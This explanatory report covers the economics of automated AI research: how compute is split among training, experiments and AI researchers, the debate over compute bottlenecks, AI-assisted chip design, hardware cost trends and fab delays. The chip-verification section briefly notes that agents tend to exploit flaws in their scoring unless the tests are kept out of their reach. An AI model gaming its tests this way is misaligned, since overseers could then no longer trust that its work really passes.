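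The best split changes as AI takes over more of the research. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks and the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, AI labour has an exponent of 0.55 × *f* in Greenblatt's formula. Leaving training aside, AI researchers should then use 20% of research compute when they do a fifth of the tasks, 38% when they do half, and 55% when they do everything. Bottlenecks between tasks lower these figures. In the earlier example with σ = 0.61 and abundant AI labour, the weight on AI labour was 5%, so a developer in that position should use about 6% of its research compute for AI researchers and the rest for experiments.

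The example undervalues research because it counts only the benefit to the next model, when a better algorithm improves every later training run.

### How the models decide

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson lets the share of the world's computing power that runs AI software researchers rise to about 10%. This is an assumption about how developers will behave, so the share doesn't change if AI researchers turn out to be more or less useful than expected.

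A tenth of the world's AI compute would be a lot to use for automated researchers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five developers it covers were together using the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. On these figures, a tenth of the world's AI compute was equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.7 million H100s. If all five developers used half of their compute for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, automated researchers would take roughly 40–60% of that half. That share is close to the best one for AI that does all research tasks, but far too large for AI that does a fifth of them.

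*GATE* calculates how a planner would divide effective compute between training, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which increases the number of AI workers available for those tasks. The planner chooses the path that maximizes the value people get from consumption over time. But it doesn't allocate compute to experiments. Software research has its own budget and doesn't compete for chips, so the model cannot show AI researchers crowding out experiments. *GATE* also has a single planner for the whole economy, whereas real developers compete and may spend more on whatever gets a product out first.

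Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and divides a fixed total of it optimally among research tasks. Tadepalli notes that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent an acceleration, and leaves the split among training, experiments and automated researchers to later research.

The AI Futures Model makes a different simplification. According to Tadepalli, it measures research in a single unit, so enough weak AI researchers can always replace a strong one. Such a model may undervalue training, because in it a developer can make up for weaker AI by running more copies. In practice, there may be research tasks that no number of weak copies can do.

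Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute used for training, experiments and automated researchers, but hold the amount of compute fixed when studying the software loop. A model in which automated researchers multiply without taking chips from other uses will tend to overstate how many years partial automation saves.

### What companies spend

The most detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI assembled them from press reports based on investor documents. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference for its products. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but spread the cost over several years. Epoch estimates the full amount for 2024 was $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch combines the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

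In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public.

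| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Inference for products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | unknown | about the same as R&D |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | not estimated |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | not estimated |

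The figures for Anthropic and for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 also come from Epoch AI, and the OpenAI figure is a projection. The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Leaving out the whole family of models it belongs to would lower the share to about 12%. All the shares measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

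In the numerical example, the best share of computing power for training was 50%. For 10% to be best, the two research exponents would have to add up to 9 instead of 1. Companies may put the other 90% into research because new algorithms also improve later models and make products cheaper to run. The 90% also includes some training, such as runs for unreleased models, so companies use less than that for experiments.

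Running AI researchers is the newest use of computing power and the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reported that the share of research compute used to run coding models inside the company had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but because it cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 1% six months earlier, and probably far less. Over the same period, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that agents used inside the company grew only about 22-fold. Larger models that need more computation per token may explain part of the difference, though the two figures may not cover the same staff.

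Human researchers' use of AI gives a rough estimate of the share of compute that now goes to automated researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who used an average of $3,000 a day, 250 days a year, and running the models cost half the customer price, the total would be $750 million a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for R&D, automated researchers would use 3% of the R&D compute. The median has since quadrupled, which would raise the share to 12% if everyone's use grew as fast. The number of researchers and their average use are guesses, but the result suggests that automated researchers still use much less compute than experiments do.

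Companies can change the split quickly. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. The next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models. These figures cover only one kind of training in one week, but they suggest that a company can give automated researchers more chips almost as soon as doing so becomes worthwhile.

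### Do experiments limit automated researchers?

Even a million AI researchers would have to share their developer's chips for experiments. Researchers usually can't tell whether a change to a training method works until they try it. Epoch AI argued against a fast software loop on these grounds in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and tries to answer. Epoch argued that if labour and experiments are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only until experiments run short. Nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, so Epoch cited a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch thought this was low enough for a software loop to die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

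Two other sources give this some support. METR (2026) describes experiment compute as a substantial share of the cost of leading AI research. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought reply, works out what different elasticities would imply. The calculation uses the constant-elasticity formula, with research labour as one input and compute as the other, and gives them equal weight. The next table shows how much faster software would improve if research labour grew and compute stayed the same. (It leaves out ideas getting harder to find.)

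| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Apart from the top row, the figures for twice the labour hardly depend on the elasticity. If partial automation doubles research labour, software progress speeds up by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 41% at an elasticity of 1. The elasticity matters more at ten times the labour, where the speed-up is 1.8 times at 0.5 and 3.2 times at 1. It matters far more at a thousand times the labour, which AI is most likely to supply after AI research is fully automated. The dispute over the elasticity therefore matters less for the years saved by partial automation than for what happens afterwards, unless the elasticity is close to zero.

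Davidson thinks the true value is probably between 0.83 and 1, higher than nearly all economic estimates, partly because those estimates mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods, companies find new ways of working that make better use of whatever they have most of. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold increase. And they measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.

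Davidson also points out that AI researchers could get more out of the same chips. They could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, make the code run faster, and test ideas on smaller models. A washing machine factory has no equivalent to that last option. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant labour, using all these methods, would speed up progress by less than a factor of ten. A speed-up of at least that size would rule out elasticities below about 0.77. This argument depends on a guess about the maximum speed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower one.

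Better algorithms also relieve the bottleneck. Forethought's earlier report by Eth and Davidson notes that past algorithmic improvements have reduced the computing power that experiments need. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

But researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs, not just on models of a given capability. In that case, better algorithms don't let them run more of these experiments, because the largest models improve too. Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, considers it a central question whether the most important improvements show up in small models or only with a lot of computing power. There is some evidence from pre-training for the second possibility. Efficiency there has improved faster at large scale than at small scale, so researchers who looked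 only at small models would have missed much of the gain.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world can therefore run far fewer experiments near the size of the largest models now, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because if the elasticity were that low, extra researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers also grew enormously, which may have hidden the effect.

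Davidson still takes the bottleneck seriously. The Forethought note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each year they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the cost of renting chips and the amount of research compute.

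Their method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. The estimate comes from the equation

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This implies that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are such good substitutes that a shortage of compute would not stop a software loop.

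Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Larger training runs have made these experiments more expensive, even though each unit of computation costs less. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

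Further checks did not settle the matter. With data only from 2020 onwards, the first estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89. The second estimate stays near or below zero throughout. Whitfill and Wu say the first version has better data. But adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

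The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This particularly undermines the second estimate, because a fixed ratio means the number of large experiments a company can run never changes. The equation also holds training compute constant, and therefore research compute too. The estimate therefore reflects only how the number of staff varied with prices, which reveals very little about whether researchers can manage with fewer experiments.

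### What experiment would decide it?

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data are too poor to resolve the dispute and that experiments are the best way to make progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to their research teams. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

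Doubling labour would probably be too small a change. In the table above, it makes progress 1.33 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. No company could reliably measure that difference between a few teams, and managers could hardly guess it. A tenfold increase, which AI labour makes affordable, would make progress 1.8 or 3.2 times as fast, and those are much easier to tell apart. A company could also cut some teams' experiment compute to a tenth. By the same formula, those teams would progress at 18% of their normal pace at an elasticity of 0.5 and 32% at an elasticity of 1, but only 10% at an elasticity of zero.

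Neither test would show whether researchers need large experiments or just a lot of compute. To find out, a company could give all its teams the same total compute but forbid some to run any experiment above a certain size. It would then have to try each team's improvements in a large training run, since an improvement that works only in small models doesn't help the next large model.

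## Can AI-assisted chip design make computing cheaper?

AI can make computing cheaper by helping engineers design better chips. But the price of computing also depends on the cost of manufacturing and memory and on the seller's profit, and AI has so far done much less to lower those.

### How companies make a chip, and what AI does

Engineers first choose an architecture, which sets the chip's calculating units, how much memory sits beside them, and how data moves between them. They then describe the logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Verification engineers test whether this code works as intended. Design software converts the code into logic gates, and layout engineers decide where the gates and wires go. Design ends at tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to a factory. The factory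 prints it onto silicon, which then goes into a package together with its memory.

Each step of chip design can take as much labour as a major software project, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a report by the developers of a chip-design agent. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from an agent that handles only some of the steps, so theirs works through all of them, up to a layout file ready for the factory. It designed a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that this took about 12 hours, and that a later version of the agent designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours. These are the developers' own results, and they show that agents can complete the whole design process, but not that the chips can compete with Nvidia's.

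A university test gives a better idea of how good AI is at architecture and logic. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) gave agents an open-source processor core that research teams had been improving for more than a decade. The agents, which ran on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, looked for bottlenecks, rewrote the core's RTL and built on the best versions, with no person involved. In less than a month, they raised the work done per clock tick by 85% and the clock speed by 27%, so the core ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast. The researchers confirmed the work per tick by simulating more than 30 trillion instructions.

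The new core takes up 33% more area but still does about 1.8 times as much work per unit of silicon. AI chips probably have less room for improvement than the original core, which lacked many techniques that large companies already use. The agents could therefore gain a lot by adding known ideas. The core is also a general-purpose processor, whereas AI chips mostly multiply matrices. The clock speed and area are estimates for an old manufacturing process, which the researchers used because the details of modern ones are confidential. The final run was short, but designing the agents' workflow took many months.

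Agents may design better chips if they start in a high-level programming language instead of writing RTL from scratch. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tests commercial agents that describe the chip in such a language, let a compiler generate the RTL, and then refine the result. It concludes that this approach is particularly promising for producing high-quality designs. It also reports that OpenAI used agents this way for its Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, though OpenAI has released no details of the process.

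Verification is harder to speed up. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that an agent can misread a requirement and then write tests that confirm the misreading. A second agent may make the same mistake. Agents can also produce more designs than engineers and test computers can check, in which case the company accepts fewer changes. Cui and colleagues kept the tests where their agents could not alter them, because agents otherwise tend to exploit flaws in the scoring.

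Mistakes in chip design are expensive. The set of masks a factory needs to print one chip design costs over $30 million for a leading manufacturing process, according to *Design Conductor 2.0*. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, the first chip back from the factory worked in only 14% of projects, and 75% of projects ran late. A design-software company sponsored the survey, and the figures are self-reported, but they suggest that faster RTL writing alone would save little time. Vendors advertise speed-ups of up to fiftyfold on selected tasks, but Wang warns against comparing or multiplying these figures because each vendor uses its own baseline and its own standard for finished work.

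### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google has used AI for physical layout the longest. Its AlphaChip method learns by trial and reward where to place the large blocks of a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the method produces in hours a layout that would take people weeks or months, and that Google used AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

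Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older software. Google's 2021 paper in Nature compared it with human experts and existing placement programs. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that a decades-old search technique and a commercial tool mostly produced better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the group had not trained the method on other chips first, had given it much less computing power, and had stopped training too early. The TPU designs are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, but it doesn't show how much worse the TPUs would have been with another tool.

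AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system, works on smaller pieces. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and that the circuit passed verification without them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google was regularly using the system to design its next TPUs and had put one of the system's circuits into silicon. Neither announcement gives the size of the gain.

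Google reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication routine in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a routine for the attention step in language models up to 32.5% faster. These gains count as software efficiency rather than better hardware because Google gets them on its existing chips.

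AI has far fewer documented results in chip manufacturing. Google DeepMind says Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) several times faster. Faster simulation may help engineers find a better process, but they still have to test it on real machines.

### The current trend

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At 49%, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

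The trend is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's earlier table had 0.1 for the past decade and 0.2 for the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to all of them. Hardware is therefore already improving almost as fast as Davidson expected it to improve with a lot of help from AI. But AI agents can have contributed very little to the present pace, because engineers designed these chips before capable agents existed.

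The growth is also uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast based on either period alone would be far off.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result from longer records, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every 5 years. These figures imply that performance per dollar doubled about every two years.

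### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors let a factory fit more circuits onto the same area of silicon. They come mainly from manufacturing research and now account for less of the progress in chips than many people assume. Nvidia's chips became about a thousand times faster on AI tasks in the decade to 2023. According to an article on StatNano (2023), the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed only a small part of this gain to Moore's law and a very large part to new number formats.

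A chip that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 needs smaller circuits and moves half as much data. Epoch AI finds that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, chips are on average 11 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Part of this gain comes from tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. The newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, and designers can halve those only twice more. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that mixing number formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Epoch AI's 49% figure mostly avoids this problem because it is based on the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as progress.

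Memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that its size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At the pace they found for 16-bit arithmetic, arithmetic becomes about 130 times as fast over ten years, while memory becomes only about 8 times as fast. Arithmetic units then spend more of their time waiting for data. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, calls data movement the dominant bottleneck for large models.

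Memory is also the most expensive part of a modern AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for half of the roughly $6,400 it costs to produce NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*).

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Silicon that does the calculations | under $960 | under 15% |
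| Everything else, including losses from faulty packages | over $1,440 | over 22% |

Epoch AI bases these figures on public reports and analysts' estimates of the cost of each part, some of which are uncertain. For example, it assumes that between 40% and 70% of the silicon pieces work. The total leaves out the cost of research and the rest of the server.

Nvidia's profit makes up more of the B200's price than any of these parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's margin on the chip is about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. If Nvidia sold the B200 at cost, a dollar would buy five times as much computation, a gain equal to about four years of progress at the current trend. Google's TPU v6e already provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that difference is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU but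 what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300.

AI could reduce Nvidia's profit margin indirectly. If agents make chip design cheap, more companies can design their own chips, as Google and OpenAI have done, and Nvidia may have to lower its prices. This might make computing cheaper sooner than better circuits would. But the saving would be a one-time gain, and it depends on whether the new competitors can get enough memory and factory capacity.

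### How much can design do alone?

Chip design has produced large gains before. Google started its first TPU project in late 2013. The chip's arithmetic units were arranged in a 256-by-256 grid, so it could use each number more than a hundred times after fetching it once. In a 2025 talk, Norm Jouppi of Google said the TPU had more than ten times better performance for its total cost. But most of this gain came from replacing general-purpose circuits with specialised ones, and designers can't repeat it on a chip that already consists mostly of specialised circuits.

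For Nvidia's B200, the gain from a better circuit design would depend largely on how much memory the chip needs. Suppose AI finds a design that does twice as much arithmetic on the same silicon. If the chip's existing memory can keep up, performance per dollar of production cost doubles. If the chip needs twice as much memory to keep the circuits busy, the production cost rises from $6,400 to about $9,300, and performance per dollar rises by only 38%. If Nvidia instead uses the better design to get the old performance from half the silicon, it saves less than 8% of the production cost.

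We can also estimate the effect from the trend in FLOP per dollar. If design accounts for half of the growth (measured in orders of magnitude), and AI doubles the pace of design while everything else continues as before, growth rises from 49% to 82% a year. If design accounts for only a quarter, growth rises to 65%. Nobody has measured design's share, which is hard to define because a new design often depends on a new manufacturing process or a new kind of memory.

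Chen and colleagues set a much more ambitious goal of making AI training and use a thousand times more efficient within ten years. Improving by 49% a year for ten years would give only a 54-fold gain. Their roadmap relies on better AI models as well as better chips, and on new ways of stacking memory and logic circuits that factories would have to learn to use.

### The hardware research equation

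Forecasting models leave out most of this detail. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson represents all hardware research with one formula:

research input = K^0.3 × L^(0.7 × (1−f)) × C^(0.7 × f)

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula for software research with an added term, *K*, for physical equipment such as test machines and experimental production lines. Equipment keeps its 30% weight no matter how many cognitive tasks AI does, and people and AI share the other 70%.

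When AI does half of the cognitive tasks, doubling AI labour raises research input by 27% in chip research, compared with 41% in software research. When AI does all the cognitive tasks, ten times as much AI labour gives only five times the research input, unless the amount of equipment grows too. Raising research input tenfold through AI labour alone would take 27 times as much AI labour.

Research input then increases FLOP per dollar through the growth equation, with the high returns that Davidson estimated for hardware (an *r* of 5.2).

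The 30% figure for equipment's share has little evidence behind it. Davidson derives it from data on research of all kinds, in which labour receives between 65% and 90% of spending, depending on how one classifies some costs. Equipment's share could therefore be between 10% and 35%. Tenfold AI labour with full automation of the cognitive tasks would multiply research input by 7.9 if the share is 10%, and by 4.5 if it is 35%. The formula also treats everything human researchers do as cognitive, so it counts a technician who loads wafers into a machine as someone AI could replace, although Davidson suggests that such work belongs with the equipment.

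Like any Cobb-Douglas formula, this one also optimistically assumes that enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Under the constant-elasticity formula from the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, with a σ of 0.61 and a fixed amount of equipment weighted at 30%, even unlimited AI labour could raise research input at most 6.6-fold.

### Design and manufacturing in one sector

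The equation has a single *f* for all hardware research, but AI already does much more in chip design than in manufacturing research. Chip design also mostly requires computers, while developing a new manufacturing process requires a very expensive production line to test it on.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that design and manufacturing research are equally large and each provides half of the growth in FLOP per dollar. Suppose also that AI does half of the cognitive tasks in design and none in manufacturing research, and that AI labour then grows tenfold.

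| | Weight of equipment | Share of cognitive tasks AI does | Growth in research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10% | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Manufacturing research | 50% | 0% | none |
| Both merged into one sector | 30% | 32% | 1.7 times |

If progress in each field is proportional to its research input, FLOP per dollar at first improves 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with the 1.7 times that the merged model predicts. But once designers have used up the gains available with existing manufacturing processes, further progress depends on manufacturing research, which AI has not sped up. The merged model does not include this slowdown, so its predicted rate stays at 1.7 times the old pace.

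Davidson concludes that the Full Takeoff Model may underestimate hardware progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term. The model starts from about $80 billion a year of semiconductor research spending. Over a few years, the more relevant figure may be the smaller amount that companies spend on designing chips for AI, which has more room to grow. Over decades, progress also depends on electronics and materials science, where spending is several times larger and therefore harder to multiply.

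Merging the two also affects the estimate of returns. Much of the past growth in FLOP per dollar came from shrinking transistors, so the *r* of 5.2 largely reflects successful manufacturing research. The model applies the same returns to AI's contribution, even if AI only improves designs. Davidson admits that the model's boundary between research and chip production is also unrealistic, because making a new type of chip sometimes requires a new factory.

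### Physical limits

Nearly all present chips use CMOS, a type of transistor circuit that loses some energy each time a transistor switches or a wire changes its charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the least energy these steps could take, which gives a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. This estimate is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Transistors also can't shrink indefinitely, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that they will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres.

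*GATE* uses this work on CMOS to set a ceiling on hardware progress. It starts from an H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, or 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. The ceiling is 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times the H100's figure.

That ceiling is very high. If a dollar's worth of chips still used as much power as it does today, reaching the CMOS limit would let a dollar buy only 207 times as much computation. The ceiling is closer to what a dollar would buy if chips were free and people paid only for electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the CMOS limit.

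Davidson's Full Takeoff Model accounts for limits on hardware progress by letting the returns to hardware research fall as FLOP per dollar rises. Davidson did not study how far present technology can go. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a new kind of hardware might improve faster than CMOS has.

The choice of ceiling only modestly affects how long the next tenfold improvement would take. At 49% a year, it would take 5.8 years with no ceiling. If hardware progress slows on the way to its ceiling by the same rule *GATE* uses for software, it would take 6.4 years with *GATE*'s ceiling and 7.6 years with a ceiling only 207 times the present level.

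## How long do chip factories delay the gains from better hardware?

A better chip design, unlike a better algorithm, has no effect until factories have made the chips and data centres have installed them. This delay reduces the time that AI's help with hardware can save. Suppose full automation of all cognitive work is ten years away at the ordinary pace, and AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. By the earlier formula, the speed-up saves 2.3 years if it takes effect at once and 1.8 years if it takes effect two years later. If full automation is only three years away, the same delay cuts the saving from eight months to less than three months.

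### From a finished design to mass production

After tape-out, the factory makes a few sample chips for engineers to test. If they find a serious fault, they correct the design and wait for new samples, which usually adds months. Most designs in the industry survey that Wang cites needed at least one more round of samples.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, says that in mass production, manufacturers usually build the packaged chips into servers for data centres. A new design that an existing fab can make doesn't require a new building, but output still takes time to grow. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, when sales began. A year later it sold 260,000 in a quarter (including the closely related H200), and a year after that 790,000. Sales then started to fall as the next generation arrived.

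The new design dominated Nvidia's sales much earlier than that. By the first quarter of 2023, the H100 and its version for China supplied about 70% of the computing power in the AI chips Nvidia sold. Buyers therefore got most of the benefit per chip within about half a year, while the number of chips took two years to peak.

### Replacing the installed chips

Even after factories start making a better chip, most of the chips in use may be old ones. Suppose the world has 100 chips and factories make 50 new ones a year, each twice as good as the old chip it replaces. After one year, half the chips are new and the average chip is 1.5 times as good as before. After two years, all of them are new and the average is twice as good.

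If owners keep the old chips running, the new design makes less difference. After two years they have 100 old chips and 100 new ones, which together do the work of 300 old chips. Without the new design they would have had 200 old chips, so the gain is 50% instead of 100%.

AI chips become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI also finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction.

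Fast growth in production shortens this part of the wait. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that AI computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, more than 60% of the computing power in use is less than a year old. If growth slowed to 25% a year and nobody retired any chips, only 20% would be that new. The installed stock therefore causes little delay now, but it would cause more if chip production grew more slowly.

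### New fabs

A design that needs a new manufacturing process, or more chips than existing fabs can make, may have to wait for a new fab. *GATE* cites a study of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. In a quick search, Davidson found estimates of two to five years. The study's figures exclude any time spent choosing a site and getting permits before construction, and a new fab may take a long time to reach full output after production starts.

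Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so its production capacity limits how many advanced fabs can open at once.

### How the Full Takeoff Model represents the delay

The Full Takeoff Model tracks annual chip production and the stock of installed chips. If production grows at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. If production starts to grow faster, the stock's growth takes time to catch up. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, this lag slightly slows the transition from partial to full automation. To estimate the world's computing power, Davidson assumes that the stock equals two years of production, the same ratio as in the example above.

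Users can also add a delay between a chip's design and its production. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a one-year delay leaves the chips on sale with about a quarter less computation per dollar than the latest designs. At the faster 2023 to 2025 pace of 49% a year, they offer a third less. The delay doesn't change how fast hardware improves while progress is steady, but any acceleration in design reaches the market a year late.

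Davidson assumes that the number of chips grows by about 22% a year once investors and governments recognise what AI can do, and would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%. These are continuous rates. From one year to the next, they correspond to growth of 25%, with a range from 11% to 49%. The central figure is an average based on three rough comparisons:

- the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, which grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021
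- munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20–45% a year
- fab construction times of two to five years, which correspond to growth of 14–35% a year if the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one

The last comparison assumes that the staff of each existing fab can help set up one more, which Davidson calls aggressive. The comparison also treats the construction delay as a growth rate. If companies started building ten fabs today, all ten might open in three years. Construction time determines when the extra chips arrive, but how many arrive depends more on money, equipment and skilled workers.

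### Adjustment costs in GATE

*GATE* has no fixed growth rate for chips. Investors can expand computing power as fast as they like, but faster expansion costs more per unit, because suppliers run into bottlenecks. Rearranging the model's formula gives the average cost of new computing power, compared with the cost when expansion is very slow:

cost multiple = ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here *x* is the computing power added per year as a share of the existing stock. By default, the adjustment timescale, *a*, is two years, based on the fab construction study, and the exponent χ is 4, which makes costs rise steeply. The table shows the cost multiple for these defaults and for the two ends of the ranges *GATE* allows.

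| Computing power added per year, as a share of the stock | Lowest settings (a = 1, χ = 3) | Default (a = 2, χ = 4) | Highest settings (a = 4, χ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 24 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |

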